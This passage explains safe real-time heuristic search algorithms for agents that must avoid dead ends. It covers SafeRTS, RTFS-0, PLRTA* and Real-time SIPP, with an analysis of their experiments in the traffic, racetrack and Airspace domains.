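FRIT also assumes that a goal is reachable from every state the agent can reach, so it can't simply replace the learning in SafeRTS. Cserna and colleagues note that other methods that avoid scrubbing assume the agent can reverse every move. The car in the racetrack domain can't do this, so an agent with a poor heuristic there may have to scrub its way to the goal.

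## How often do cautious agents survive, and how much speed do they lose?

The version of SafeRTS that Cserna and colleagues tested has no proof that it reaches a goal, so the evidence for it comes from their experiments. They ran LSS-LRTA*, simple safe search with k = 10, S0 and SafeRTS on the 100 traffic grids and from the 75 racetrack starting positions. They varied the action duration from roughly 100 to 10,000 expansions per action.

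The number of expansions per action measures the planner's speed relative to the agent's. It rises tenfold if the computer is ten times faster or if the agent takes ten times as long over each action.

### What counted as a failure

A run succeeded if the agent reached a goal within 10 minutes of processor time and 20 GB of memory. Cserna labels the results "survival rate" in his dissertation, which is slightly misleading because a car that was safely parked when the time ran out counted as a failure, just like a car that hit a wall.

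The two kinds of failure seem to have affected different algorithms. Most LSS-LRTA* failures were collisions. In traffic, Cserna and colleagues link the few failures of simple safe search to agents that stayed comfortable but made no progress, and they say that S0 sometimes ran out of time. The published curves combine both kinds of failure, so they may understate how often the cautious algorithms kept their agents unharmed.

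In the earlier version of traffic, Kiesel and colleagues removed the dead ends by teleporting the agent back to the start whenever it hit an obstacle. Because a collision only delayed the agent, they could compare the algorithms by goal achievement time alone. When a collision ends the run, the comparison must also include the success rate.

### Success rates

Cserna and colleagues plot the success rates without printing percentages. The scale starts at 40 per cent for traffic and at zero for racetrack, which suggests that the worst results, presumably those of LSS-LRTA*, were much worse in racetrack. Their descriptions of the results support the following comparison:

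| Algorithm | Traffic | Racetrack |
|---|---|---|
| LSS-LRTA* | Failed on many grids, especially with short actions | Failed on many starts, especially with short actions |
| Simple safe search | Much safer than LSS-LRTA*, with a few failures when actions were short | Much safer than LSS-LRTA*, but failed at least one start at most action durations |
| S0 | Safer than LSS-LRTA*, but occasionally ran out of time | Better than LSS-LRTA* and simple safe search, but failed at least one start at most action durations |
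| SafeRTS | No failures | No failures |

LSS-LRTA* did better with more time to plan, but it still lost agents at 1,000 expansions per action. Cserna found the same weakness when he tested real-time search on a simulated robot that controls its acceleration rather than its speed. On maps with long open stretches, the robot accelerated towards the goal and could not always slow down before reaching an obstacle.

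S0 probably beat simple safe search in racetrack because breadth-first search takes so much computation there, but S0 was not reliable either, since it finds ways to stop only by chance. Cserna and colleagues report that the version of SafeRTS that commits to several actions at once was the only real-time algorithm in the tests that solved every problem at every action duration.

### What zero failures can show

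If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 runs is (1 − p)^100. An algorithm that fails on 1 per cent of runs would still have a 37 per cent chance of a perfect record, and one that fails on 3 per cent would have a chance of just under 5 per cent. The traffic result is therefore good evidence that SafeRTS fails on fewer than about 3 per cent of such grids. By the same calculation, the result from the 75 racetrack starts is good evidence of a failure rate below about 4 per cent.

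A failure rate of 1 per cent would be too high for many uses. A delivery robot that made ten trips a day would get stuck or crash about once every ten days.

The runs at other action durations used the same grids and starting positions, so they don't tighten these limits much. They mainly show that the result doesn't depend on one particular planning speed. The racetrack limit applies only to other starting positions on the same three tracks, which are too few to estimate how often SafeRTS would fail on a new track.

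The comparison with LSS-LRTA* is stronger evidence. Both algorithms faced the same problems, and LSS-LRTA* failed often while SafeRTS never did, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The traffic result also does more than confirm the theory, since most of the agents probably started outside a bunker, where no theorem guarantees their safety. SafeRTS still got each of them across without being hit by an obstacle. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* later reported no dead ends for SafeRTS in its own tests either.

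All of this evidence comes from simulations in which the planner predicts every movement correctly. The tests also count only expansions, so the results leave out the time spent running the safety predicate, calculating d_safe and backing up comfort. This time is probably small in these two domains, but it could matter where the predicate is slow to evaluate.

### How long the agents took

Cserna and colleagues divide each goal achievement time by the time needed to execute an optimal plan, excluding planning time. Suppose an optimal plan has 100 steps and each action takes as long as 100 expansions, so executing the plan takes 10,000 expansions. A real-time agent that plans for 100 expansions before it moves and then takes 150 steps needs 15,100, or 1.51 times the optimum. An agent that waits for A* to expand 50,000 states and then follows the optimal plan needs 60,000, or 6 times the optimum.

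If actions took ten times as long, A* would need only 1.5 times the optimum, because its 50,000 expansions would take up a smaller share of the total time. The real-time agent would still need 1.51 times the optimum if it took the same route, but with ten times as much lookahead it would probably find a shorter one.

SafeRTS had shorter goal achievement times than the other real-time algorithms, and in traffic it did almost as well as A*. A* is only a reference point in traffic, because its plan would be out of date by the time it finished planning.

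The plots' axes extend to 14 times the optimum in traffic and 500 times in racetrack. Some of the highest values might come from A*, since all of its planning time is counted, which matters most when actions are short. But scrubbing could also cause long delays for the real-time algorithms.

Cserna and colleagues plot an algorithm's time only at action durations where it solved every problem in the domain. Otherwise, a reckless agent that collided on every crowded grid and finished only the easy ones would have an excellent average time.

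The rule also removes most of the evidence about how much caution slows an agent. LSS-LRTA* rarely solved every problem in either domain, so few of its times appear. Simple safe search and S0 are also mostly missing from the racetrack plot, which leaves SafeRTS and A* for most action durations. The claim that SafeRTS was faster than the other real-time algorithms in racetrack therefore rests on few direct comparisons.

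Comparing SafeRTS with an optimal plan doesn't isolate how much caution slows the agent either. An agent might take twice as long as the optimal plan because it rejected fast moves that it couldn't prove safe, but a short lookahead or scrubbing could cause the same delay. Separating these causes requires an agent with the same limited lookahead that recognises dead ends instantly. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* added such an agent in 2019.

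### How fast the cars drove

Cserna and colleagues also measured the cars' average velocity on the most cluttered of the three tracks. Cars were faster with SafeRTS than with simple safe search or S0, and more lookahead increased their velocity under every real-time algorithm. The plot's velocity axis runs from 1 to 8 cells per step.

They describe SafeRTS as more robust than LSS-LRTA* but do not claim that it was faster, so a car using LSS-LRTA* may well have driven at least as fast until it crashed. Average velocity is also an imperfect measure of progress, because a car that drives quickly up and down the same stretch of track gets no closer to the goal.

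### The speed limit that lookahead sets

A cautious car can't drive faster than its planner can prove safe. If the planner must find a way to stop within k steps, the car's top speed is k − 1, because the next action uses one step and each remaining step lowers the speed by at most one.

The cost of this limit depends on how much open road there is. The following table shows how many steps a car needs to cross an open stretch from rest, if it doesn't have to stop at the end:

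| Lookahead, k | Highest speed | Steps for 100 cells | Steps for 1,000 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 35 | 335 |
| 10 | 9 | 16 | 116 |
| Unlimited | No limit | 14 | 45 |

With a limit of 9, the car covers 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45 cells in its first nine steps and needs seven more for the remaining 55, for a total of 16. With no limit, it can keep accelerating and needs only 14 steps, since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105. With a limit of 3, it covers 6 cells in three steps and needs 32 more for the other 94, for a total of 35.

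A moderate speed limit adds little time on a short or winding track. Over 100 cells, raising the limit from 3 to 9 saves 19 steps, and removing it saves only two more. If the car must stop at the end of the 100 cells, it needs 20 steps with no limit and 21 with a limit of 9, since even the fastest car has to start braking halfway. Over 1,000 cells, however, the car with a limit of 9 takes more than two and a half times as long as the car with no limit.

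Simple safe search may not have time to look ten steps ahead, so its speed limit can be lower than 9. With 1,000 expansions on an open track, it is sure to find a way to stop only if the car's speed is 3 or less. SafeRTS is much less restricted, because a proof guided by d_safe takes nine expansions for a car at speed 9 on an open track. This is probably the main reason its cars drove faster.

Simple safe search can exceed the limit of k − 1, because its later search by f may find a stopped car more than k steps away and so justify a higher speed. This is probably rare in racetrack, where the search by f favours accelerating cars. Simple safe search can also exceed the limit more dangerously, when it finds no safe action and falls back on the rule of LSS-LRTA*.

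### Trading speed for safety

A cautious agent with a very small lookahead can be safe but stuck in place. For example, a parked car on an open road might have a planner that expands only one state per action. With that one expansion, the planner finds that the car can stay where it is or move off at speed 1, but it can't confirm that the car could stop again afterwards. If the agent requires proof that a move is safe, the car stays parked.

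With two expansions, the planner can also expand the state at speed 1 and find that the car can stop from there. The car can then travel at speed 1 and cross 100 cells in 100 steps. If the planner chose its expansions perfectly, each additional expansion would allow one more unit of speed, so ten would be enough for speed 9.

But proving that the car can stop would use all ten expansions, leaving none for finding out which way it should drive. A planner that uses more of its expansions for exploration finds better routes but proves fewer of them safe. SafeRTS uses at least half of its expansions for exploration, so it needs more in total before its car can drive at the same speed.

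More lookahead helps with both survival and speed, but only if there are safe states to find. In the traffic domain, where one cell in ten is a bunker, there is usually a bunker within three steps, and breadth-first search finds it in at most 19 expansions. If only one cell in a hundred were a bunker, the agent would have to look 11 steps ahead to find one as reliably, even in the middle of an empty grid. That could take 891 expansions, about 47 times as many.

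With 100 expansions, an agent can fully search only five steps ahead. At the lower density, the chance of a bunker within that distance is about 45 per cent. An agent already in a bunker would often have to choose between waiting there and leaving without a known refuge, and the obstacles would have more time to hit it on the way to the next bunker.

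## How should planning time be divided between the goal and safety?

SafeRTS alternates between exploration and safety proofs until its time runs out. *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* argues that a planner should finish exploring before it starts any proofs. Each proof in SafeRTS targets the frontier state that looks best at that moment, but exploration then continues past it. By the end of the round, that state is inside the local search space, and a frontier state further along the same path would have been easier to prove safe.

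Suppose a car is driving along a clear corridor, and partway through the round the best frontier state is T, where the car has speed 4. A proof for T takes four expansions, one each for speeds 4, 3, 2 and 1. Exploration then expands T again, which puts its successors with speeds 3, 4 and 5 on the frontier. If the planner had waited until then, it could have found a way to stop from the successor with speed 3, using only three expansions. That proof would also have made T comfortable, because T leads to that successor.

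### The five theorems

The 2019 analysis turns this observation into five theorems:

1. If the path from a state to safety stays inside the region that exploration has already expanded, proving the state safe takes no further expansions.
2. If the path continues past the frontier, the proof takes additional expansions.
3. If an interior state's proof has to cross the frontier, some frontier state has a shorter proof.
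4. Proving that frontier state safe is worth as much as proving the interior state safe.
5. Proving a given set of states safe never takes more expansions after further exploration than before it.

Theorem 1 holds because exploration has generated every successor of an interior state, and the planner backs up comfort from any safe state it generates. For Theorem 3, the shortest path from an interior state x to a safe state z crosses the frontier at some state y, so the path from y to z is shorter by the number of steps between x and y. Theorem 4 follows from the back-up rule, because a path from y to z makes x comfortable as well. The proof of Theorem 5 adds states to the search graph one at a time and relies on Theorem 3 for the claim that no addition makes the remaining proofs harder.

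### Do shorter proofs take fewer expansions?

The proof of Theorem 3 compares path lengths, but Theorem 5 is about the number of expansions. A search guided by d_safe can expand many states that aren't on the path it returns, so a shorter path can take more expansions to find.

For example, suppose T has two successors, U and V. The shortest path from T to a safe state goes through U and takes three steps, but d_safe leads a search from U through 20 dead ends first. The path through V takes five steps, and d_safe leads straight along it. A search from T expands V rather than U and reaches a safe state after five expansions. Theorem 3 identifies U as the frontier state with the shorter proof, but a search from U takes 22 expansions.

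The conclusion of Theorem 5 still holds if the planner starts the proof from T itself and looks up the successors of interior states in the main search tree instead of expanding those states again. The search then visits states in the same order as before, but in the example it takes four expansions instead of five.

A larger gap between the theorem and the algorithm is that Theorem 5 compares the effort of proving the *same* states safe at two different times, but a planner that waits will usually choose different states. By the end of exploration in the corridor, the frontier state with the lowest f might have the car at speed 7. Proving it safe takes seven expansions, compared with four for T. A successful proof makes more of the path comfortable and lets the car accelerate. But if time runs out first, the attempt yields no proof, whereas SafeRTS would already have proved T safe.

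According to the paper's abstract, the new approach provably "performs at least as well as SafeRTS". The theorems support a narrower claim about how much effort safety proofs take, and they don't show that the agent reaches its goal sooner.

Within a single round, proving early that T is a dead end can't save the planner any expansions overall compared with waiting. The proof requires expanding every state reachable from T, which is at least as many states as the planner would have wasted by exploring there.

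Interleaving has an advantage when the planner doesn't know how long it has. SafeRTS is an anytime method, so the planner can stop it at any moment and use what it has found. Suppose the planner expects 100 expansions but has to stop after 40. SafeRTS will have attempted at least one proof by then, whereas a planner that reserves its first 50 expansions for exploration will have attempted none and will have found safe states only by chance. The argument for proving safety last therefore depends on knowing a reliable time bound in advance.

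### RTFS

The researchers built their redesign, the Real-time Framework for Safety (RTFS), around such a bound. It leaves four choices open:

- The exploration ratio sets the share of each round's expansions that go to exploration.
- The exploration method decides which states the planner expands during that time.
- The proof allocation rule decides which frontier states the planner tries to prove safe and how many expansions each gets.
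- The target selection rule ranks the states that the agent could head for.

In each round, the planner explores, attempts its proofs and learns new h values. It then removes the dead ends it has found, backs up comfort and commits to the highest-ranked target. Unused expansions carry over to the next round. If the domain doesn't allow that, the planner divides them between more exploration and more proofs in the same ratio.

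RTFS stops if the target selection rule returns nothing. Its pseudocode has no separate step for the identity action, so an agent can stand still only if the rule returns the agent's current state as a target.

RTFS can explore with any method that builds a search tree, though A\* is the obvious choice. Each successful proof makes more states comfortable when the tree is narrow and deep.

Deciding how to divide time among safety proofs is probably the hardest choice, because the planner has to decide when to abandon a proof. Another frontier state might be easier to prove safe, but the agent might have less reason to go there. The researchers compare this to dividing time among several algorithms without knowing which will finish first. They suggest that learning could help, but their experiments use a simple rule.

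That rule belongs to RTFS-0, a version of RTFS that they made as similar to SafeRTS as they could. It explores with A\*, uses safe-toward-best and divides its expansions equally between exploration and proofs. With 100 expansions per round, the two algorithms compare as follows:

| | SafeRTS | RTFS-0 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of proofs | Throughout the round | After all exploration |
| Expansions for exploration | At least 50 | 50 |
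| Limit on the first proof | 10 expansions | 50 expansions |
| After finding that the target is a dead end | Leaves it on the frontier | Removes it and tries the next-best state |

### The Airspace domain

The researchers designed Airspace because they thought the existing test domains could make a planner look better or worse for reasons unrelated to safety. An agent has to cover a fixed horizontal distance, 100,000 cells in the main tests. Its speed equals its altitude, so at altitude 10 it moves 10 cells per step. At each step it can climb or descend by one or stay level, as long as it remains on the map and the straight line to its next position is clear.

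Each cell above altitude 1 contains an obstacle with a fixed probability p. An agent flying level at altitude a passes through a cells per step, so its chance of a collision on each step is 1 − (1 − p)^a. With p = 0.05, this is 14 per cent at altitude 3, 40 per cent at altitude 10 and 62 per cent at altitude 19. The heuristic divides the remaining distance by the maximum speed and ignores the obstacles, so it leads the search towards higher altitudes, much as the racetrack heuristic leads it towards higher speeds.

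An agent can easily reach the goal by flying at altitude 1 all the way, but that takes about 100,000 steps. A perfect agent averages 13 cells per step at p = 0.05 and needs only about 7,700 steps. The test therefore measures how fast an agent flies when flying faster is riskier.

Airspace limits the effect of any single choice. It also rules out scrubbing, because the agent never returns to a state it has left. The agent can repeat a state only by standing still at altitude 0, where the speed is zero.

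The researchers measured how hard safety proofs are by testing 100,000 states at each altitude. The last row below adds the cost of failed attempts, on the assumption that the planner picks states at a given altitude at random:

| Altitude | 3 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of states with a path to safety | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Expansions in a successful proof | 4 | 10 | 18 | 32 | 53 | 68 |
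| Expansions in a failed proof | 1 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 14 | 7 |
| Approximate expansions per success, including failures | 4 | 10 | 19 | 40 | 90 | 180 |

Successful safety proofs take 17 times as many expansions at altitude 19 as at altitude 3. If failed attempts are included, each success takes about 45 times as many expansions, because 94 per cent of states at altitude 19 have no path to safety. A planner that uses 50 expansions per round for proofs could expect about one success per round at altitude 13 and about one every four rounds at altitude 19.

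### RTFS-0 against SafeRTS in Airspace

The main comparison used 10 random Airspace maps with p = 0.05 and altitude limits of 10, 14 and 20. The planners had up to about 100 expansions per round and committed to one action at a time. The comparison also included two oracles, agents with an unrealistic advantage. One was A\* with its planning time not counted, which gives the highest possible speed. The other, Safe-LSS-LRTA\*, had the usual limited lookahead but could recognise every dead end instantly.

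RTFS-0 had a higher average speed than SafeRTS and closed the gap to Safe-LSS-LRTA\* faster as the number of expansions grew. Both algorithms closed that gap more slowly when the altitude limit was 20. The results are plotted as curves without printed values. The plot of the real-time algorithms in the *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* extended abstract has an axis marked from 4 to 8 cells per step, so even Safe-LSS-LRTA\* seems to have flown much slower than the 13 cells per step that A\* reached.

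The gap to Safe-LSS-LRTA\* shows how much performance an agent loses by proving safety, because Safe-LSS-LRTA\* needs no safety proofs and spends all its expansions looking for the goal. The gap shrinks with more planning time, which suggests that much of the loss comes from having too few expansions to both search for the goal and prove safety.

None of the planners entered a dead end. At 7 cells per step, a single run takes over 14,000 decisions, so surviving ten runs is a demanding test. Still, the agent starts in a safe state and can always continue once it reaches altitude 1, so a planner that stores its path down to that altitude should survive.

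The order of its proofs may not fully explain RTFS-0's advantage over SafeRTS, because RTFS-0 also allows longer proofs. In a round of 100 expansions, SafeRTS may attempt only two proofs, with budgets of 10 and 20. An average successful proof takes 21 expansions at altitude 11 and 45 at altitude 15. SafeRTS would often give up on proofs this long, while RTFS-0 could finish them within its budget of 50. Testing SafeRTS with larger proof budgets would help separate the two effects, but the researchers didn't do this.

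Cserna used a similar order in SafeTLP, his planner for city driving. He compared it with a planner that searches breadth-first for trajectories ending in a stop. He reports that on a simulated 100-metre road, SafeTLP expanded about a thousandth as many states and drove faster on average. The comparison shows the value of a directed search for safety, but it doesn't test interleaving.

Some of the extra speed also came from letting SafeTLP's backup plans brake harder than passengers would find comfortable, since the car would follow those plans only in an emergency. At 10 metres per second, a car needs 50 metres to stop at a comfortable 1 m/s² but only about 28 metres at 1.8 m/s², so a planner that allows harder braking can prove higher speeds safe.

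### Tuning the framework

The researchers then varied the exploration method and the exploration ratio on five Airspace maps with fewer obstacles. The text gives the obstacle density as 0.05, the same as in the main tests, but a figure caption gives 0.01. Cserna's dissertation repeats both numbers, and the *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search* poster labels one of the plots with 0.01. The published abstract omits these experiments.

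The speeds also suggest a density of 0.01. The best possible average was 70 cells per step on these maps, compared with 13 on the main ones. An agent flying level at altitude 13 with a density of 0.05 has a 49 per cent chance of a collision at each step. At altitude 70, the chance is a similar 51 per cent with a density of 0.01, but 97 per cent with a density of 0.05, so 0.05 is almost certainly a misprint.

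The alternative exploration methods change how much weight the planner gives to h. Weighted A\* expands the state with the lowest g + w × h, where w is greater than 1, so it searches more deeply towards the goal than A\*. With w = 1.1, the agent flew up to 20 per cent faster than with ordinary A\*. Larger weights made the agent slower, and it was slowest with greedy best-first search, which ignores g.

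The result for greedy search makes sense in Airspace. Without g, the planner searches deeply but ignores how many steps a route takes, so it ranks a state 30 cells ahead that takes ten steps to reach above one 28 cells ahead that takes four.

Weighted A\* also gave steadier results. With ordinary A\*, the agent's speed dropped sharply at certain numbers of expansions. The researchers think exploration sometimes stopped partway through a group of states with equal f, leaving a poor state at the top of the frontier. A deeper tree seems to break this pattern.

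The experiments used exploration ratios of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Speed increased as the ratio fell, but fluctuations also grew. With a ratio of 0.1 and 100 expansions, the planner uses 10 to explore and has 90 left for proofs, which is enough for the long ones that high altitudes require.

This conflicts with the design of SafeRTS, which always spends at least half of its expansions on exploration. But Airspace needs unusually little exploration, since the goal is always straight ahead and there are no cul-de-sacs. In a maze, a planner with only 10 expansions for exploration might choose the wrong direction and spend the rest of its expansions proving that direction safe.

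Combining w = 1.1 with a ratio of 0.1 doubled the agent's average speed compared with RTFS-0. The researchers tuned this combination for Airspace and don't recommend it in general. The settings can make a large difference, but a user with a different domain would have to find new ones.

### What remembering dead ends saves

RTFS also records the unsafe states found during failed proofs, so that later searches can skip them. This requires one extra flag per state but no extra search, since those states were already visited during the proof.

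To estimate the saving, the researchers added the flags to SafeRTS and gave it roughly 50 to 250 expansions per round in Airspace. The flags saved 0.5 to 2.5 per cent of expansions, or at most two or three in a round of 100. This made no significant difference, but the researchers call the result "a mild performance improvement" in their conclusion.

Airspace may be close to the worst case for this method. The agent never goes back, so it has little use for stored information about places it has passed. The researchers expect larger savings where an agent often returns to the same region or where dead ends form large pockets. Scrubbing would make the agent return to the same region, but they designed Airspace to prevent it.

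### Racetrack and traffic

On the racetrack, RTFS-0 was better at proving safety and worse at reaching the goal. The researchers tested 10 random starting positions on each of two tracks, with the agent again committing to one action at a time. They report detailed results for one track and say the results for the other were similar.

RTFS-0 could head for the frontier state with the lowest f in every experiment on this track. With 20 expansions per action, SafeRTS had to choose a state that ranked about seventh on average. Cars using RTFS-0 also drove faster than those using SafeRTS, at about the same speed as those using Safe-LSS-LRTA\*. Yet with small to medium lookaheads, SafeRTS reached the goal sooner than either.

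All the algorithms were close to optimal with short actions, but their goal achievement times rose steeply as longer actions gave them more planning time, and Safe-LSS-LRTA\* became 50 times slower. These times are measured in planning rounds, so the longer duration of each action doesn't explain the increase. The researchers suspect scrubbing, in which cars drive past the same places many times before finding the way out.

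They conclude that racetrack is unsuitable for evaluating safe planners. The result for Safe-LSS-LRTA\* partly supports this. The agent knows every dead end, so poor safety information can't be slowing it down, and the problem must lie in its search for the goal. A misleading h will steer an agent wrong if it always follows the lowest f, and SafeRTS may have benefited because it couldn't always follow it.

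But the same result also limits what we can conclude about RTFS-0. Better safety proofs let an agent follow its heuristic more closely, which helps only if the heuristic is good. Airspace largely guarantees a good heuristic, because flying faster always brings the agent closer to the goal. A real driver faces detours and dead-end streets, so racetrack may be the more realistic test in that respect.

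In traffic, where the planners committed to several actions at a time, both algorithms solved every problem, but their goal achievement times fluctuated so much that neither was consistently faster. The published abstract mentions "undesirable phenomena" in racetrack and traffic, and reports results only for airspace, the only one of the three domains where RTFS-0 clearly won.

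## What changes when moving obstacles make places unsafe only for a time?

In the traffic domain, whatever the planner learns about a cell applies only at one moment. Thomas, Ruml and Shimony (2024), in *Real-time Safe Interval Path Planning*, give the example of a food delivery robot waiting for the light at a pedestrian crossing. If the robot learns that it can't cross at this moment, this is correct but almost useless, because it has to check again a moment later. If it learns that the crossing is closed, with no time attached, its estimate will be too high once the light changes. If the crossing is the only way to the customer, the robot may then never deliver the food.

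Adding the time to the state prevents the second mistake but causes the first. Time has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many states, and Cheng (2019) points out in *Real-time Heuristic Search in Dynamic Environments* that the states the agent has learned about soon lie in the past. LSS-LRTA* gets out of a pocket by raising the estimates of states it returns to, but an agent whose states include the time never returns to the same state, even when it returns to the same place.

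### Separating walls from moving obstacles

Partitioned Learning Real-Time A*, or PLRTA*, keeps permanent and temporary costs apart. Cannon (2011), in *Robot Motion Planning Using Real-Time Heuristic Search*, developed the algorithm, and Cannon, Rose and Ruml (2014), in *Real-time heuristic search for motion planning with dynamic obstacles*, tested it against six others. It splits both g and h into a static part, which covers travel around walls, and a dynamic part, which covers moving obstacles:

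f = g_static + g_dynamic + h_static + h_dynamic

A state consists of the robot's position, heading and speed, and the time. PLRTA* stores h_static without the time, so if the robot learns that an alcove is a dead end, it can still use that knowledge when it returns an hour later. It stores h_dynamic for the full state. After each lookahead, the planner updates the two parts separately, using the learning rule of LSS-LRTA* for both.

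The planner doesn't know where the obstacles will go. It extends each obstacle's recent movement in a straight line and represents its future position as a probability distribution. The cost of an action then depends on the chance of a collision:

cost = P(collision) × 1,000 + 5

The 5 is the cost of time for each action, and it applies only while the robot is away from its goal. Each action lasts half a second, so a 1 per cent chance of a collision adds 10 to the cost, the same as one second of delay.

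These predictions can make a state look worse than it is. Cannon gives the example of an obstacle standing directly in front of the robot. The planner expects the obstacle to stay there and learns high values for moving forward at each of the next few steps. If the obstacle leaves straight away, the robot keeps waiting because the stored values are out of date. PLRTA* therefore reduces each dynamic value in equal steps until it reaches zero:

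value after n rounds = learned value × (1 − n/N), for n up to N

In the 2014 tests N was 4, so a learned value of 20 would fall to 15, 10, 5 and then 0 within two seconds.

Decay can also keep the robot trapped. Cannon describes a robot in a large pocket formed by moving obstacles. The robot learns high values inside the pocket and starts to leave. If those values decay before it gets out, it turns back, and this can repeat indefinitely.

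The tests used 36 pairs of start and goal positions on a map 20 metres square, with up to ten obstacles following hand-traced paths. Each run lasted 60 seconds. With ten obstacles, PLRTA* had a mean cost 5.5 to 25 times lower than the other algorithms, and it was the only one that averaged less than one collision per run. SafeRTS was much better at avoiding collisions in traffic, but there the planner could predict every obstacle exactly.

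A version of PLRTA* without decay did just as well. Cannon and colleagues explain that the planner raises a dynamic value only for one place at one time, and only when every path onward from there is likely to meet an obstacle, so the dynamic values affect very few states. The advantage over LSS-LRTA* therefore probably came mostly from keeping the static values it learned.

Cannon's original version also applied the dynamic values to the same place at other times. At the crossing, a robot using this version would stay away until its learned value had decayed, then come back to check, regardless of the light. A planner that knows when the light will change can do better.

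### Safe intervals

Safe Interval Path Planning (SIPP), which Phillips and Likhachev introduced in 2011, assumes that the planner knows all future obstacle movements. It groups consecutive times when a place is free into a single safe interval. Each combination of a place and an interval is one state. If an obstacle occupies a cell only from time 20 to time 22, the cell has two states, one before the obstacle passes and one after, however finely the planner measures time. Actions also have intervals during which the agent can start them.

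This makes the crossing easy. The two sides of the street are always free, and crossing takes 1 unit of time but can't start before time 10. The planner expands one state and finds that the robot can reach the other side at time 11.

"Safe" here means only that no obstacle is in the way, so a place that is safe now can still be a dead end. Thomas and colleagues keep the word for consistency with earlier work, but note that "valid" or "allowed" would sometimes be more accurate.

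For each state, SIPP stores only the earliest time the agent can arrive, because an agent that arrives early can wait. Waiting requires stopping, and the original algorithm assumes that the agent can stop instantly. Ali and Yakovlev point out in *Safe Interval Path Planning with Kinodynamic Constraints* that this often isn't true in practice. Cannon and colleagues left SIPP out of their comparison because their simulated robots could not always follow its paths. They also mention motorcycles and aeroplanes, which have to keep moving to stay stable. The fast cars in racetrack would have the same problem.

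### Arrival time as a function of departure time

SIPP plans before anything starts to move, so it needs the best route for only one departure time. A real-time agent may return to a place later, when a different route is best. Thomas and colleagues therefore replace single costs with arrival-time functions, a method from Thomas, Shimony and colleagues, in *Any-Start-Time Planning for SIPP*. Such a function gives the earliest time the agent can arrive for each time t at which it might depart:

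| Departure time t | Arrival time |
|---|---|
| Before ζ | ∞ (not possible) |
| From ζ until α, or until β if that is earlier | α + Δ |
| From α until β | t + Δ |
| β or later | ∞ (not possible) |

Here ζ is when the starting interval begins, α is the earliest departure time that requires no waiting, β is when the route closes, and Δ is the time spent moving. An agent that departs before α has to wait along the way, so it arrives no earlier than if it had left at α.

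To combine two edges, the planner allows for the fact that the agent reaches the second one Δ₁ later than it started the first:

ζ = ζ₁

α = max(α₁, α₂ − Δ₁)

β = min(β₁, β₂ − Δ₁)

Δ = Δ₁ + Δ₂

The result has the same four-part form, so the planner can keep adding edges in the same way.

Suppose the robot is 3 units of time away from the crossing, and the light lets it start crossing from time 10 until time 30. The walk to the kerb has α₁ = 0, β₁ = ∞ and Δ₁ = 3, while the crossing has α₂ = 10, β₂ = 30 and Δ₂ = 1. The whole route therefore has α = 7, β = 27 and Δ = 4. If the robot leaves at any time up to 7, it arrives at 11, and if it leaves at 20, it arrives at 24. If it leaves at 27 or later, it reaches the kerb too late to cross.

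The light opens again at time 60, giving the robot a second chance to cross, which has its own arrival-time function. A robot that leaves at time 28 misses the first opening but can still arrive at 61. The planner keeps both functions and, for each departure time, uses the one that gives the earlier arrival. Thomas and colleagues call such a collection a compound arrival-time function.

### A detour that a single number hides

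Thomas and colleagues show why real-time learning needs these functions with an example of three places, S, X and G. The agent starts at S, its goal is G, and it can expand one state per decision. The direct edge from S to G takes 1 but opens only at time 80. The detour takes 1 from S to X and 10 from X to G. Both of its edges are always open, so the agent could reach G at time 11.

If the agent stores a single number for each place, that number must not overestimate the cost for any departure time. So h(S) = 1, which is correct from time 80 onwards. At time 0 the agent can see that the direct edge would require a long wait, so it moves to X. From X, going straight to G costs 10, while going back to S appears to cost only 1 + h(S) = 2. The agent learns h(X) = 2 and goes back. At S, h(S) stays at 1 because that is still correct for a late departure.

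It therefore moves back and forth between S and X until the direct edge opens at time 80, and reaches G at time 81. Unlike in ordinary scrubbing, the estimates stay the same, and the agent escapes only because the edge opens.

Now suppose the agent applies the same learning rule separately to each departure time. If it starts with h(S) = 1 and h(X) = 2, its first moves are the same, but its estimates rise:

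| Time | Agent at | Cost through the other place | Cost straight to G | Learned cost | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 1 + 2 = 3 | 81 | 3 | to X |
| 1 | X | 1 + 3 = 4 | 10 | 4 | to S |
| 2 | S | 1 + 4 = 5 | 79 | 5 | to X |
| 3 | X | 1 + 5 = 6 | 10 | 6 | to S |
| 4 | S | 1 + 6 = 7 | 77 | 7 | to X |
| 5 | X | 1 + 7 = 8 | 10 | 8 | to S |
| 6 | S | 1 + 8 = 9 | 75 | 9 | to X |
| 7 | X | 1 + 9 = 10 | 10 | 10 | to G, if the tie goes that way |

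The agent arrives at time 17, or at 19 if the tie is broken the other way. It still scrubs a little, but the low value for departures after time 80 no longer hides the higher value for earlier ones. With two expansions per decision, even the agent that stores one number per place would find this detour, though a detour through enough places would trap it again.

### RTAS, MedATFS and MaxATFS

Thomas and colleagues call the problem of planning this way within a fixed time bound Real-time SIPP. They propose three algorithms, which differ in how much they learn after each lookahead. All three keep a static value for each place, as PLRTA* does, and learn the dynamic part as a function of time. The tests compared them with PLRTS, a version of PLRTA* for safe intervals that learns only single numbers:

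| Algorithm | Static values it updates | Dynamic values it updates |
|---|---|---|
| PLRTS | All expanded states | None, since they are always 0 |
| RTAS | Current state | Current state |
| MedATFS | All expanded states | Current state |
| MaxATFS | All expanded states | All expanded states |

The dynamic values in PLRTS are always 0 because a single number has to be valid for the best departure time, when the agent doesn't have to wait.

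The agent moved in four directions on a grid, and each move took 1 unit of time. The researchers used four maps with 32 random sets of moving obstacles on each:

| Map | Share of time each cell is blocked | Length of safe intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Random obstacles | 25% | 500–1,000 |
| Level from the game *Dragon Age: Origins* | 50% | 500–1,000 |
| Warehouse with narrow corridors | 10% | 500–1,000 |
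| One large cup-shaped pocket | 50% | 10–100 |

They gave the planners from 4 expansions per move up to roughly the number SIPP would need to solve the whole problem at once.

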